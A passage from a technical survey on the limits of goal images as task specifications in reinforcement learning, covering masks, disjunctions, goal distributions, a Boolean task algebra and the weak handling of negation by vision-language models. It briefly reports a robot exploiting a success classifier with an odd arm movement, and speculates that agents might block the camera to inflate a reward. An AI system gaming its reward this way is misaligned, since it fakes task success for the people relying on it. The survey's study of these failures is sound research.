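*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) plans by searching for actions with a world model. It splits the goal image into four "slots" of 128 numbers, each meant to describe one object or other part of the scene. It then pairs every slot with its closest counterpart in the predicted outcome and minimizes the total squared distance. In 50 simulated trials of a stacking task, it succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 20% for a version without separate objects. On a button-pressing task, the separation made almost no difference (64% and 62%). The total has one term per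 slot, so a user could in principle leave an object unconstrained by dropping its term, but the published objective includes all four.

*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter goal still, counting only an exact match with the goal state as success. A generator proposes intermediate goals for the agent, which tend to change only a few objects at a time. Adding these intermediate goals raised the success rate by more than 150% on the hardest task tested. The generator is given the current scene, so an intermediate goal can show that scene with one block moved and everything else in place. A picture can express this "leave the rest alone" conjunction because the system makes the picture during the task, although the final goal still fixes every object.

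These systems make long conjunctions easier to achieve, which is useful when the user wants the whole scene copied. They don't let the user state a shorter conjunction, although with separate objects this would take only a small change.

### Relations between objects

Even a perfect mask can't express some simple conditions. Nasiriany and colleagues give the example of a robot packing items into a box. The task depends on where the items are relative to the box, and the box could be anywhere. A photograph shows the items inside the box at one spot on the table. If the mask fixes the items' positions, the robot will take them to that spot even after someone has moved the box. If the mask leaves their positions unconstrained, the robot doesn't have to pack them at all.

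A mask treats each attribute separately, so if a masked picture accepts two states, it also accepts the states produced by swapping the value of one attribute between them. That attribute either had the same value in both states or was free. Suppose one good outcome has the box and the items on the left of the table, and another has both on the right. Swapping the box's position produces a state with the items on the left and the box on the right, so any mask that accepts both good outcomes also accepts items lying on the bare table.

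The bin in the small world doesn't move, but "both red blocks in the same place" is the same kind of relation. It is true in 18 states, since there are three places the red blocks can share, three places for the blue block and two positions of the drawer. A mask that accepts both red blocks in the bin and both in the drawer has to leave the positions of both blocks unspecified, so it also accepts one in the bin and the other in the drawer. The smallest masked goal set that covers all 18 states contains all 54 states of the world.

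One remedy is to describe each object by its offset from a chosen object, the anchor, as Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) do in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. The offset is the object's position minus the anchor's. If the box is the anchor, an item in the box has nearly the same offset wherever the box is. A mask over offsets can then fix this value, with a tolerance for the size of the box, and leave everything else free.

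Derstroff and colleagues apply the idea to the agent's observations, not its goals, but their results show how much the choice of coordinates can matter. Across 13 Atari games, switching to offsets raised the average score of the same type of network from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is roughly human level. On altered versions of the games, the agent with offsets lost 4% of its score, while the one with absolute positions lost 30%.

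Someone also has to choose the anchor. Derstroff and colleagues typically use the player's character in Atari games and the ball in table football, and they leave automatic selection to future work. A single anchor also makes only some relations easy to state. With the box as the anchor, "both red blocks in the same place" means that two offsets are equal, and exchanging values between two good states still breaks this condition. The offsets don't include the anchor's own position, so "the items in the box and the box on the left" also requires a fixed landmark in the scene. Nasiriany and colleagues avoid anchors by replacing the goal state with a probability distribution over states, which can require the items' positions to vary together with the box's.

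## Disjunctions: accepting either of two outcomes

"Drawer closed or empty" is a disjunction, which is true when at least one of its conditions is. A photograph can show only one way to satisfy it. The user could photograph a closed drawer with all three blocks inside, or an open, empty drawer with all three blocks in the bin. An agent given one of these photographs will treat the other scene as a failure. If the user supplies both, the result depends on how the agent combines them.

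### Why blending two pictures fails

Averaging two acceptable goals can produce a goal the user doesn't want. Suppose the state is a position on a line, the user would accept 0 or 10, and the tolerance is 1. The acceptable positions run from −1 to 1 and from 9 to 11. An agent that aims for the average, 5, accepts positions from 4 to 6, none of which the user wants. Raising the tolerance to 6 includes every acceptable position, but the agent then accepts everything from −1 to 11, and two thirds of that range is wrong.

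An agent can end up aiming for the average of two goals without being told to. For goals at 0 and 10, the sum of the squared distances is x² + (x − 10)², which equals 2(x − 5)² + 50 and is smallest at 5. With unsquared distances, the sum is 10 everywhere between the goals, so an agent at 5 has no reason to move to either goal.

Averaging encoded photographs has the same problem. The average of the two drawer encodings might be closest to the encoding of a half-open drawer with a block still in it, which does not satisfy the instruction, or it might match no real scene.

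### Why no single picture is close enough

With equal weights on the four attributes of the small world, the only goal set that covers all 35 good states is the entire world. One could try to avoid this by using unequal weights. The distance from a picture is then the sum of the weights of the attributes that differ, so a weight of zero masks an attribute.

In fact, no combination of picture, weights and tolerance gives the right goal set. Whatever the picture shows, at least one good state differs from it in all four attributes:

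- If the picture shows the drawer open, close it and move every block to a different place. The drawer is closed, so the new state is good wherever the blocks are.
- If the picture shows the drawer closed, open it and move every block to a different place outside the drawer. There are three places, so ruling out the drawer and the place in the picture always leaves at least one. The drawer is empty, so the new state is good.

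This state's distance from the picture is the sum of all four weights, the largest distance possible. Any tolerance that accepts it therefore accepts all 54 states, including the 19 in which the drawer is open with something inside.

The proof covers any reading that accepts states close enough to the picture, provided that the distance depends only on which attributes differ and never decreases when another attribute differs. A reading that accepts only states far enough from the picture is outside the proof and can express this instruction.

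### Rewarding the nearest of several pictures

The agent can avoid blending by keeping the pictures separate and measuring its distance from whichever is nearest. For pictures g₁ to g_k, the reward is:

r(s) = −min over i of ‖e(s) − e(g_i)‖

On the line, this reward is 0 at both goals and −5 halfway between them, so an agent at 3 does best to head for 0 and an agent at 8 for 10. With a tolerance, the goal set is the union of the separate pictures' goal sets, as "or" requires.

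In *Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) apply the same rule to objectives scored from 0 to 1, so "A or B" gets the higher of the two scores. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that should either sweep or vacuum, which they say is difficult or impossible to express as a weighted sum of the two scores. With equal weights, sweeping the whole house without vacuuming scores 0.5, the same as doing half of each job. Taking the higher score gives 1 for the finished job and 0.5 for the two half-finished ones.

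They trained one agent in a small grid world with three objectives, using logical formulas drawn from a list of 50,000. On 100 formulas it had not been trained on, the agent did about as well as agents trained separately on each one. However, the formulas combined objectives that already had their own scores, which a user with only a camera would still have to supply.

The drawback of the nearest-picture rule is that it can need many pictures. At zero tolerance, "drawer closed or empty" needs one picture for each of the 35 states that satisfy it. Giving each picture its own tolerance reduces this to 15. Eight of them show a closed, empty drawer and have a tolerance of 1, and together they cover 28 states. The other seven show a closed drawer with two or three blocks inside and need exact matches.

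Masks reduce the number further, to 9. One picture of a closed drawer, with all the blocks left free, covers 27 states. In the remaining 8 states the drawer is open and empty, and each needs its own picture, because leaving any block free would also allow that block to be in the drawer.

The list grows quickly as the world gets larger. With n blocks, the instruction is true in 3^n + 2^n states and needs 2^n + 1 masked pictures:

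| Blocks | States in the world | Exact pictures needed | Masked pictures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 35 | 9 |
| 5 | 486 | 275 | 33 |
| 10 | 118,098 | 60,073 | 1,025 |

If a mask had an extra option for "anywhere except the drawer", two pictures would be enough for any number of blocks, but that option is a negation.

An incomplete list can still be useful. Two exact photographs of good scenes give the agent an alternative when it cannot reach one of them, and they never lead it to accept a failure. However, the agent will reject the other 33 good states.

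### Goals as probability distributions

The goal distributions that Nasiriany and colleagues use for relations between objects can also take the place of a list of pictures. Their method, DisCo RL, rewards the agent at every step with the log-likelihood of its current state under the goal distribution p_g:

r(s) = log p_g(s)

A single goal state is the special case in which the distribution puts all its probability on that state. A mask is another special case, in which the distribution is uniform over the attributes that the user doesn't care about.

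Goal distributions can also express any reward that depends only on the state. Given a reward r(s), let p_g(s) = e^{r(s)} / Z, where Z is the total of e^{r(s)} over all states. Then log p_g(s) = r(s) − log Z, where log Z is the same for every state. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the policy can't affect how long an attempt lasts.

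For "drawer closed or empty", r(s) can be 1 in the 35 good states and 0 in the other 19. Z is then 35e + 19, or about 114.1, so each good state has a probability of about 0.0238 and each bad one about 0.0088. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 1, as do the values of r(s). The bad states keep some probability because a probability of zero would require r(s) to be minus infinity.

This makes goal distributions as expressive as state-based rewards, but no easier to write down. An arbitrary distribution over the 54 states has 53 free parameters. Designers therefore pick a family of distributions with fewer parameters, and Nasiriany and colleagues note that this choice determines which rewards the policy can pursue. They tried three families.

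The simplest is the Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Up to an additive constant, the reward is −½(s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ). The covariance matrix can capture the relation between items and a movable box, which a mask cannot do. Suppose an item's position x and the box's position y both vary widely but always stay close. The reward is then approximately −(x − y)²/2v, where v is the variance of the gap between them, so it depends on the gap and hardly at all on where the box is. The project page of Nasiriany and colleagues shows a task of this kind, in which a robot has to put a red block in a sliding tray wherever the tray is.

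A Gaussian has one peak, so it can't express separate alternatives. The best-fitting Gaussian for examples at 0 and 10 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. Its reward is 0 at the midpoint and −0.5 at each example, so the agent again aims for the average.

The second family, a mixture of four Gaussians, solves this because it can have up to four peaks. With two equal peaks at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood is about −1.6 at either peak and −13.4 at the midpoint. When peaks are this far apart, the nearest one accounts for almost all the likelihood, so the reward behaves much like the nearest-picture rule.

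Mixtures work less well when the alternatives overlap. Suppose half the probability is spread evenly over the 27 states with the drawer closed, and half over the 16 with the drawer empty. The 8 states where it is both closed and empty receive a share from each half, so each is about 2.7 times as likely as a state where the drawer is closed with something inside. An agent that has closed a non-empty drawer has already met the goal, but it can still get more reward by emptying it. Each state where the drawer is empty but open is also about 1.7 times as likely as one where it is closed with something inside, because fewer states have an empty drawer. A user with no preference needs all 35 acceptable states to be equally likely.

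The third family is for images. The goal is a Gaussian over the numbers that a variational autoencoder produces from each image.

### What DisCo RL achieved

The user doesn't have to work out means and covariances by hand, because the system can fit the distribution to examples of success. In the 2021 experiments, Nasiriany and colleagues used 30 to 50 examples for each distribution. They tested one simulated task per family:

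- With a single Gaussian, a robot arm had to move a red object into a box and ignore three other objects.
- With the four-part mixture, a cursor in a flat two-dimensional world had to move one object to any one of four locations.
- With the autoencoder, the arm had to move its hand to a fixed location and ignore visual distractions, using only 48 × 48 pixel images.

The DisCo RL paper compared its method with an agent that received the true reward and with VICE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to recognize success. In results averaged over five runs, DisCo RL often matched the agent with the true reward and consistently beat VICE. VICE often failed to learn anything, possibly because it was designed for hundreds or thousands of examples.

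Only the second task is a disjunction, and the agent received exact object coordinates for it. The image task had one correct hand position. These results therefore show that an agent can learn to pursue alternatives from a few dozen examples, but not that it can do so from photographs.

In a second set of experiments, the system broke a long task into steps, such as moving four blocks into a box one at a time. For each block, it used 30 to 50 pairs of states to learn how a scene with that block in place relates to the final scene. Given a new final state, it could compute a goal distribution for each step. This version completed significantly more steps than VICE or an agent that used hindsight relabelling to pursue the final state directly. The relabelling agent had no access to the example pairs, so part of the advantage may come from splitting up the task.

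### Planning towards a distribution

A goal distribution with two peaks doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose one of them. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020) studies planners for robots whose movements are uncertain. The planners predict a distribution q over where the robot will end up and compare it with the goal distribution p_g in two ways.

One comparison averages −log p_g over the predicted end states, and minimizing it amounts to maximizing DisCo RL's reward at the final step. The other averages −log q over the goal states, so it penalizes a plan whose predicted end states leave out any part of the goal. In a navigation task whose goal distribution had two peaks, the robot went to one peak or the other under the first comparison, depending on the solver's starting guess. Under the second, the plan stopped between them. Conkey and Hermans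 observe that stopping in between may suit surveillance, where a robot has to stay near several targets, but that most planning problems call for choosing one.

Goals with sharp boundaries make the choice harder. If every state outside the goal set has zero probability, the first comparison is infinite for all of them, so a planner that improves its plan in small steps has no direction to follow. Conkey and Hermans therefore use the second comparison for such goals. But if the predicted distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, the second comparison is lowest when its mean is at the average position of the goal states. For two separate regions of equal size, that average is again the midpoint between them. A planner for "either region" would need softer boundaries or a search method that doesn't rely on small improvements.

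In their most practical experiment, the goal for a simulated seven-jointed arm was a mixture of six groups of hand positions for grasping a box. They placed the box at 100 random locations on a table and drew 100 hand positions from the mixture for each location. On average, the arm couldn't reach 39.53 of the 100 positions, and 2.38 of the six groups were mostly out of reach. When the planner used the whole mixture as its goal, it led the arm to a reachable group 96.4% of the time, without checking in advance which groups were reachable. A conventional planner could also avoid unreachable positions, but it would have to check each candidate before planning. Like a second photograph when one of the blocks is stuck, the mixture gives the planner another acceptable outcome to pursue.

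### From distributions to encoded rewards

More recent work has moved from goal distributions to policies that take almost any reward function as input. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent receives a new task after training and must perform it without further practice. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the problem for a set of rewards that may include every possible reward function or only the tasks of interest.

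Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) describe one such system in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*. A user labels a small number of states with their rewards, and an encoder compresses these into a list of numbers that specifies the task for the policy. During training, the encoder learns to produce lists from which a second network can predict the rewards of other states. The training tasks are random reward functions of three types, one of which rewards reaching a single goal state. For "drawer closed or empty", the user would label scenes 1 if either condition held and 0 otherwise, and the encoder would have to infer the rule. In simulated tests, the system matched or outperformed earlier methods, which tended to do well either at reaching goal states or at other kinds of reward, but not both.

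The list of numbers has a fixed length, which limits what it can express. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, points out that some reward functions must therefore share an encoding, and that it is difficult to choose which ones to group together. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the encoding as "necessarily an approximation". This limit is more severe for goal images.

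Ollivier also proves that the best policy for a shared code maximizes the average of the rewards sharing it. Averaging rewards can have the opposite result from averaging goals. If one reward is a spike at 0 and the other is a spike at 10, their average has a spike at each, and an agent that maximizes it will go to one of them rather than to 5, the average of the goals. One family of training tasks that Ollivier considers has rewards of this form, with several randomly chosen goal states, each with its own weight. When the weights are equal and positive, the reward represents "any of these goal states".

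Single goals remain common in robotics. *ACDC* (2026), which trains simulated robot arms, describes it as typical to reward coming within a tolerance of one goal.

### Learning success from examples

A success classifier estimates the probability that an image shows a completed task. The user supplies many pictures of success, which can show different outcomes, and the robot uses the classifier's output as its reward. In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a real robot learned to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. It usually chose the slot nearest to where its arm started. Singh concludes that classifiers are more expressive than goal images, especially when several images describe the goal.

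Unlike the nearest-picture rule, a classifier doesn't need a picture of every acceptable outcome, because it generalizes from examples. But examples of success alone don't determine where the goal set ends. In the small world, even examples of all 35 good states would fit 2^19 = 524,288 different properties, since each of the other 19 states could be a success or a failure. One of these properties is true of every state. To rule out the wrong ones, the classifier needs examples of failure or an assumption about the unlabelled states.

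A robot can exploit a classifier's wrong guess. Singh describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. It found an odd arm movement unlike any in the classifier's training data, and the classifier rated the result a certain success although the object wasn't on the marker. VICE addresses this by treating the states that the robot visits as examples of failure and retraining the classifier as the robot learns. VICE needed thousands of pictures of success, so a later version also asks the user about selected images from the robot's own experience. It needed about 80 pictures of success and 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers, and it learned its tasks in one to four hours on a real robot. Each answer labels a specific scene as inside or outside the goal set, which a photograph of a different success can't do.

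In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) train a network to predict whether the agent's actions will lead to success, without using a separate reward. They call the general problem example-based control. When the user gives only one example, it becomes the ordinary problem of reaching a goal state.

Eysenbach and colleagues identify another ambiguity, which affects how the agent ranks alternatives. How often an outcome appears among the success examples depends partly on how often the user tried for it. Someone who tidies a room might usually put things on an eye-level shelf because it is convenient. If the robot's own experience mostly involves lower shelves, it may conclude that the eye-level shelf is a better outcome, even though the user would accept either. They also consider a cautious alternative that assumes the worst case about the user's habits.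 The agent then tries to reach many of the example outcomes, which protects it against mislabelled examples, but a disjunction requires reaching only one.

With 200 examples per task, the method outperformed earlier ones on seven simulated manipulation tasks. It learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer a nail, two tasks on which none of the other methods made any progress. It also worked from images on three simpler tasks. In one, the robot had to reach for an object whose size changed on every attempt, so it could never reproduce any of the example scenes. On harder tasks with images, all the methods struggled.

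## Negations: absence, and anything but this

Negated instructions come in two kinds. "Nothing on the table" requires an absence and is true in 16 of the small world's 54 states. "Any arrangement but this one" excludes one state and is true in the other 53.

These instructions require very different amounts of work. The exclusion holds in 98% of states, so a robot can usually obey it by doing nothing. The absence holds in only 30% of states, and a robot that starts with all three blocks on the table has to move them all. Everyday requests often combine an exclusion with a positive goal, as in "put a block in the bin, but not the blue one".

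A photograph of an empty table shows the absence of blocks, but it also fixes where every block went and whether the drawer is open, so it shows just one of the 16 states. If the goal is to avoid an arrangement, and the agent is given a photograph of that arrangement, an ordinary goal-image agent would try to reproduce it.

A photograph also doesn't indicate which absence matters. An empty table has no blocks on it, but it has no cups or basketballs on it either. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, for which they collected 12,118 images with captions that describe only what is missing. They regard "there is no basketball" as correct but trivial for most scenes, so they kept to absences that create a hazard, such as a missing guard on an angle grinder. The images alone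 could not have supplied that criterion, which came from the researchers' interest in safety.

### Why no picture is close enough

Matching with equal weights and a tolerance already did badly on "nothing on the table", and unequal weights don't help. The proof for "drawer closed or empty" carries over, because whatever the picture shows, the following changes produce a good state that differs from it in all four attributes:

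- Move each block that is in the bin to the drawer, and each block that is in the drawer to the bin.
- Move each block that is on the table to either the bin or the drawer.
- Open the drawer if it is closed, and close it if it is open.

As before, any tolerance wide enough to accept the new state accepts all 54, including the 38 with something on the table.

The exclusion fails for a similar reason. For any picture, eight states differ from it in all four attributes, since each block has two other places and the drawer has one other position. All eight are equally far away, so the agent accepts either all of them or none. A goal set of 53 states leaves out only one state, so it includes at least seven of the eight, and the agent must accept all eight. A tolerance wide enough to include the farthest states includes every state, so the agent excludes nothing.

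Rewarding the nearest of several pictures does work for both instructions. With masks, "nothing on the table" needs 8 pictures, one for each way of dividing the blocks between the bin and the drawer. The exclusion needs 7, each of which fixes one attribute at a value it doesn't have in the forbidden state and leaves the others free. With n blocks the numbers are 2^n and 2n + 1, so ten blocks would need 1,024 pictures for the absence and 21 for the exclusion. The absence needs more because every block has to be off the table at once, while a single difference is enough to avoid the forbidden state.

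### Staying away from a picture

A single picture is enough if the agent accepts states far from it instead of close to it. The user photographs all three blocks on the table, masks the drawer's position, and requires the greatest possible distance, which is 3. Every block must then be off the table. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 arrangements of the blocks and two positions for the drawer, so the goal set contains exactly the 16 correct states.

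The mask matters here. Suppose the drawer is open in the photograph and the agent counts it like any other attribute. If the agent requires a distance of at least 3, it accepts all 16 correct states, but also 12 incorrect ones in which it has closed the drawer and left one block on the table. If it requires a distance of 4, it rejects those 12, but also the 8 correct states in which the drawer is open.

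Excluding a single state is simpler, because the user can photograph that state and accept any distance above zero. Requiring a minimum distance from an image can also express "drawer closed or empty", which no maximum distance from an image could. Suppose the image shows the drawer open with all three blocks inside, and the distance gives the drawer's position a weight of 3 and each block a weight of 1. If the required distance is at least 3, the agent can either close the drawer or take out all three blocks.

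The "not" in these examples comes from the instruction to stay away from the pictured state. An agent that uses the ordinary reading would take the photograph of three blocks on the table as a request to put them there, so someone has to tell it which reading to use. An engineer could build in the stay-away reading permanently, but then no picture could express "red block 1 in the bin". For any picture, at least one of the states farthest from it would have red block 1 in the drawer or on the table.

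Staying away is also riskier with a learned encoder. In the small world, the greatest distance is a known number, and an agent can reach it only by moving blocks and the drawer. Distances between encodings have no such limit. An agent trying to maximize them might gain more by sweeping the blocks onto the floor or holding its arm in front of the camera than by tidying up.

The idea that the "not" has to come from outside the picture is much older than goal-image agents. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in his First World War notebooks that one can deny that a picture is correct, but can't negate the picture itself. Sol Worth, who studied film as a form of communication, made a similar case in his 1975 essay "Pictures Can't Say Ain't".

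No-smoking signs are pictures that everyone understands, but they express negation through a symbol, the red bar across the cigarette. The bar doesn't depict anything, and people have to learn its meaning. It has the same function as the order to stay away.

In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) trained agents on instructions of this kind. The agents moved around a grid of objects, with the instruction drawn in an extra row above the map. A picture of an object meant "reach this", and the same picture followed by a negation sign meant "reach something different from this".

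To check whether the agents followed the sign, the researchers used maps with two unfamiliar objects, one that earned a reward and one that earned a penalty. Reliable instructions pointed to the rewarding object, and deceptive ones to the penalized object. An agent that follows instructions should therefore score well with reliable instructions and badly with deceptive ones. A random walker scores 1. After training on 20 objects, a network whose layers matched the layout of the grid scored 4.40 with reliable negated instructions and 0.14 with deceptive ones. A standard network for Atari games scored 3.94 and 3.97, so it evidently ignored the instruction.

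The matched network showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap, after training on only six objects. Earlier work had suggested that agents need about 100 examples to learn negation. An agent can therefore learn a "not this" sign from only a few objects and apply it to new pictures, although the picture only identifies the object to avoid.

### An algebra of tasks

"Not" can also apply to what the agent has learned, with no mark on the goal image. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) combines tasks with "and", "or" and "not" so that the agent can solve the new task without further training.

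In their framework, each attempt finishes in one of several end states. A task gives every end state either a high reward, r_high, or a low one, r_low. The rewards of combined tasks are:

- A or B: max(r_A, r_B)
- A and B: min(r_A, r_B)
- not A: (r_high + r_low) − r_A

The last formula swaps the two rewards by subtracting each from their sum. If the high reward is 2 and the low reward is −0.1, the sum is 1.9, so an end state worth 2 becomes worth −0.1, and one worth −0.1 becomes worth 2. The formula gets this sum by adding the rewards from the universal task, which gives every end state the high reward, and the empty task, which gives every end state the low reward.

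To act on these rewards, the agent needs a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action. Ordinary value functions can't be combined in this way because they record only the best available outcome. Suppose task A accepts end states 1 and 2, and task B accepts 2 and 3. If 1 is the nearest success for A and 3 is the nearest for B, neither value function contains anything about 2, the only end state that satisfies both tasks.

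Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train an extended value function Q(s, g, a), which gives the value of taking action a in state s when the agent intends to finish in end state g. Finishing anywhere else brings a very large penalty, so the agent learns a route to every end state, including those the current task doesn't reward. To act, it chooses the action with the highest value across all end states.

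The same arithmetic works on these values because the best route to g is the same in every task. The value for task A is the reward collected along the way, C, plus the final reward, r_A. Reflecting the values gives:

(C + r_high) + (C + r_low) − (C + r_A) = C + (r_high + r_low − r_A)

The right-hand side is the value for "not A". The rules for "or" and "and" carry over, since adding C to two rewards doesn't change which is larger. The proof assumes that all the tasks share states and actions, that each action has a predictable result, and that tasks differ only in how they reward end states.

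In the small world, every state could be an end state if the agent had a "stop" action. To express "nothing on the table", the agent would learn three tasks, one for each block being on the table, along with the universal and empty tasks. It would combine the three block tasks with "or" and reflect the result. Any end state with a block on the table has a high reward in at least one of these tasks, so its reward is low after the reflection. The other 16 end states get the high reward.

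The method needs few base tasks even when there are many end states. The designer numbers the end states in binary and defines one task for each digit, which rewards the end states where that digit is 1. For K end states, this takes ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 1 tasks. Six tasks are enough for the 54 states of the small world, and their combinations cover all 2^54 properties. The agent still has to learn to reach each of the 54 states, and the user has to supply a formula.

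### Testing the algebra

The first experiments used a grid with four rooms and an end state at the center of each. The agent learned two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms, and could then solve all 16 possible tasks. Given the task "neither top nor left", it went to the bottom-right room, which neither of its training tasks had rewarded. In a version with 40 end states, the formula gives 6 base tasks, although a caption in the paper says 7. An earlier method that could only combine tasks with "or" needed 40. The extended value function took only a constant factor more training than an ordinary one.

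The second set of experiments used a video game in which the agent collected objects of two shapes and three colors. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect anything blue or square, only blue squares, or anything blue or square but not both. The last task includes a negation, but the researchers didn't test a plain "not blue" in this game.

The agent in the game received its current view and its end states as color images, so it used goal images throughout. Each image identified an end state, and the values determined whether the agent should seek or avoid it. A system that uses goal images can therefore handle negation, as long as it applies the negation to something other than the images.

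Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) make the separation more explicit in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*. They prove that a task in this framework is equivalent to the set of end states it rewards highly, so "not" is the complement of that set. The agent then needs only the value functions for the universal and empty tasks. For any new task, it takes the values of the wanted end states from the universal task's function and the values of all the others from the empty task's.

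This also avoids a source of error. Learned values are approximate. A maximum or minimum returns one of them unchanged, but the reflection combines three into a new value, so Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that negation is especially prone to error. In a grid with 16 end states, they made the agent's moves go in the wrong direction up to half the time. Scores fell for both methods, but further for the original algebra. The advantage disappeared in the video game, which they attribute to its simpler tasks.

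Unpredictable moves are also a theoretical problem. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that combined policies were usually optimal or very close to it when moves sometimes slipped. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this can't hold in general. In some worlds with K end states, each of the 2^K − 1 non-empty goal sets has a different best action. For example, a slippery path that leads to either A or B is a good choice if the user would accept either, but may be a bad one if the user would accept only A. The agent can't tell this from separate values for reaching A and reaching B.

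Skill Machines, a later system from 2024, extends the algebra to instructions about sequences of events. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof say it can handle tasks such as delivering coffee before collecting the mail, or avoiding cells that contain decorations. "Never step on a decoration" is a negation about the whole route. No set of end states or photographs of the final scene can express it, because the agent could step on a decoration and still finish in the right place.

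### Leaving the "not" to language

Most people would rather type "nothing on the table" than write a formula. A vision-language model can score how well a sentence fits an image, and that score could replace the distance from a goal image. The agent would then depend on how well the model handles the word "nothing".

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested this ability with NegBench, a collection of about 79,000 examples. Most of the models were versions of CLIP, which encodes images and sentences as lists of numbers that can be compared directly. In one test, the model had to choose the correct description of a photograph from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer named objects that were present, but only 3% of the time when the correct answer was that something was absent.

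Random guessing would give 25%, so CLIP's errors were systematic. CLIP gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same encoding. It therefore matches a photograph of a dog more closely to "no dog" than to "no cat", even though only the second is true. An agent rewarded with CLIP's scores for "no blocks on the table" might earn the most by leaving the blocks there.

Larger models of the same type did no better. Further training on tens of millions of synthetic captions, many containing negations, raised CLIP's overall accuracy on another set of photographs from 39.2% to 54.4%, but a reward based on the improved model would still often be wrong.

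Models that answer questions in words have also had trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that they did much worse on negated questions than on the originals. As models got larger, their performance on negated questions first fell and then rose, which gives some reason to expect better results from newer models. The 2026 tests by Jiang and colleagues still found that models struggled to describe hazardous absences, but that task is harder because the model also has to work out what should have been there.

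An image generator could also turn the negated sentence into a goal image, but the picture would still show only one acceptable outcome and might include the forbidden item. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests eleven generators on excluding properties and relations, but not on leaving out whole objects, as "nothing on the table" requires. It also warns that negated statements are easier to satisfy by chance than positive ones, so a model that ignores a negation can still pass some of the tests.

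### Robots told what not to do

In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements, handle negation. Their simulated benchmark, NegaBench, pairs ordinary instructions with negated ones such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". The robot has to complete the task while obeying the exclusion.

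The researchers tested three models after training them on affirmative instructions only. They then tried two remedies, training on demonstrations of negated instructions and a cheaper method of their own called NegaAlign:

| Model | Affirmative instructions | Negated instructions | Negated, after negated demonstrations | Negated, with NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% | 68.85% | 57.75% |
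| π0 | 68.20% | 15.40% | 71.25% | 63.30% |
| π0.5 | 92.77% | 2.60% | 88.60% | 88.45% |

The models' physical skills can't explain the low scores, since the negated tasks required the same movements as the affirmative ones. Training on negated demonstrations removed most of the gap, so these models can learn to follow exclusions, but for π0.5 this took about 180 hours of training, compared with 4.6 for NegaAlign.

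Li and colleagues also had a small vision-language model (2 billion parameters) look at the scene and rewrite each negated instruction as an affirmative one. With π0.5, this raised success on negated instructions to 55.70% but reduced success on affirmative ones to 71.58%. Rewriting "any food except the chips" as "the hamburger" replaces a set of acceptable outcomes with a single one, much as a goal image does. A larger rewriting model might make fewer mistakes.

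NegaAlign keeps more of the set during training. For each negated instruction, the researchers list the affirmative instructions that would satisfy it and one that would violate it. In the chips example, the hamburger and the fries are acceptable. The method adds a few layers to the model and trains them so that, under the negated instruction, the model encodes the camera image much as it would under an acceptable affirmative one. The researchers focused on the image encoding because of an experiment in which they blocked connections inside the network. When the instruction could no longer affect this encoding, the robot's actions no longer differed between acceptable and forbidden instructions.

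On a real robot arm, NegaAlign raised π0.5's success rate on negated instructions from 12.4% to 88.8% over five household tasks, with 50 trials of each. The same team designed the method and the benchmark. The method adapts a robot to a given set of negated instructions, so its performance on unfamiliar ones is uncertain. Someone also has to write out which outcomes each "not" allows before training. The benchmark covers forbidden objects, attributes and destinations, as well as comparisons and combinations of constraints, but not clearing a surface completely.

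## Quantified properties: any, all, exactly one

"Nothing on the table" covers every block in the room without naming any of them. Logicians call words that do this, such as "all", "some", "none" and "exactly one", quantifiers. In the small world, each arrangement of the red blocks accounts for six states:

| Instruction | Arrangements of the red blocks | States |
|---|---|---|
| At least one red block in the bin | 5 | 30 |
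| Both red blocks in the bin | 1 | 6 |
| Exactly one red block in the bin | 4 | 24 |
| No red block in the bin | 4 | 24 |

An agent that knows every object in the room does not need quantifiers. *Learning to Ground Existentially Quantified Goals* (Funkquist, Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2024) explains that a planning program can replace "all" with a conjunction and "some" with a disjunction. If there are two red blocks, "all red blocks in the bin" becomes "red block 1 in the bin and red block 2 in the bin", which one masked photograph can express. "Exactly one" requires "and", "or" and "not" together, because either red block 1 is in the bin and red block 2 is not, or the other way round.

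A photograph can only show a witness, meaning one particular state that satisfies the property. A photograph of red block 1 in the bin and red block 2 on the table is a witness for both "at least one red block is in the bin" and "exactly one red block is in the bin".

### Counting mismatches

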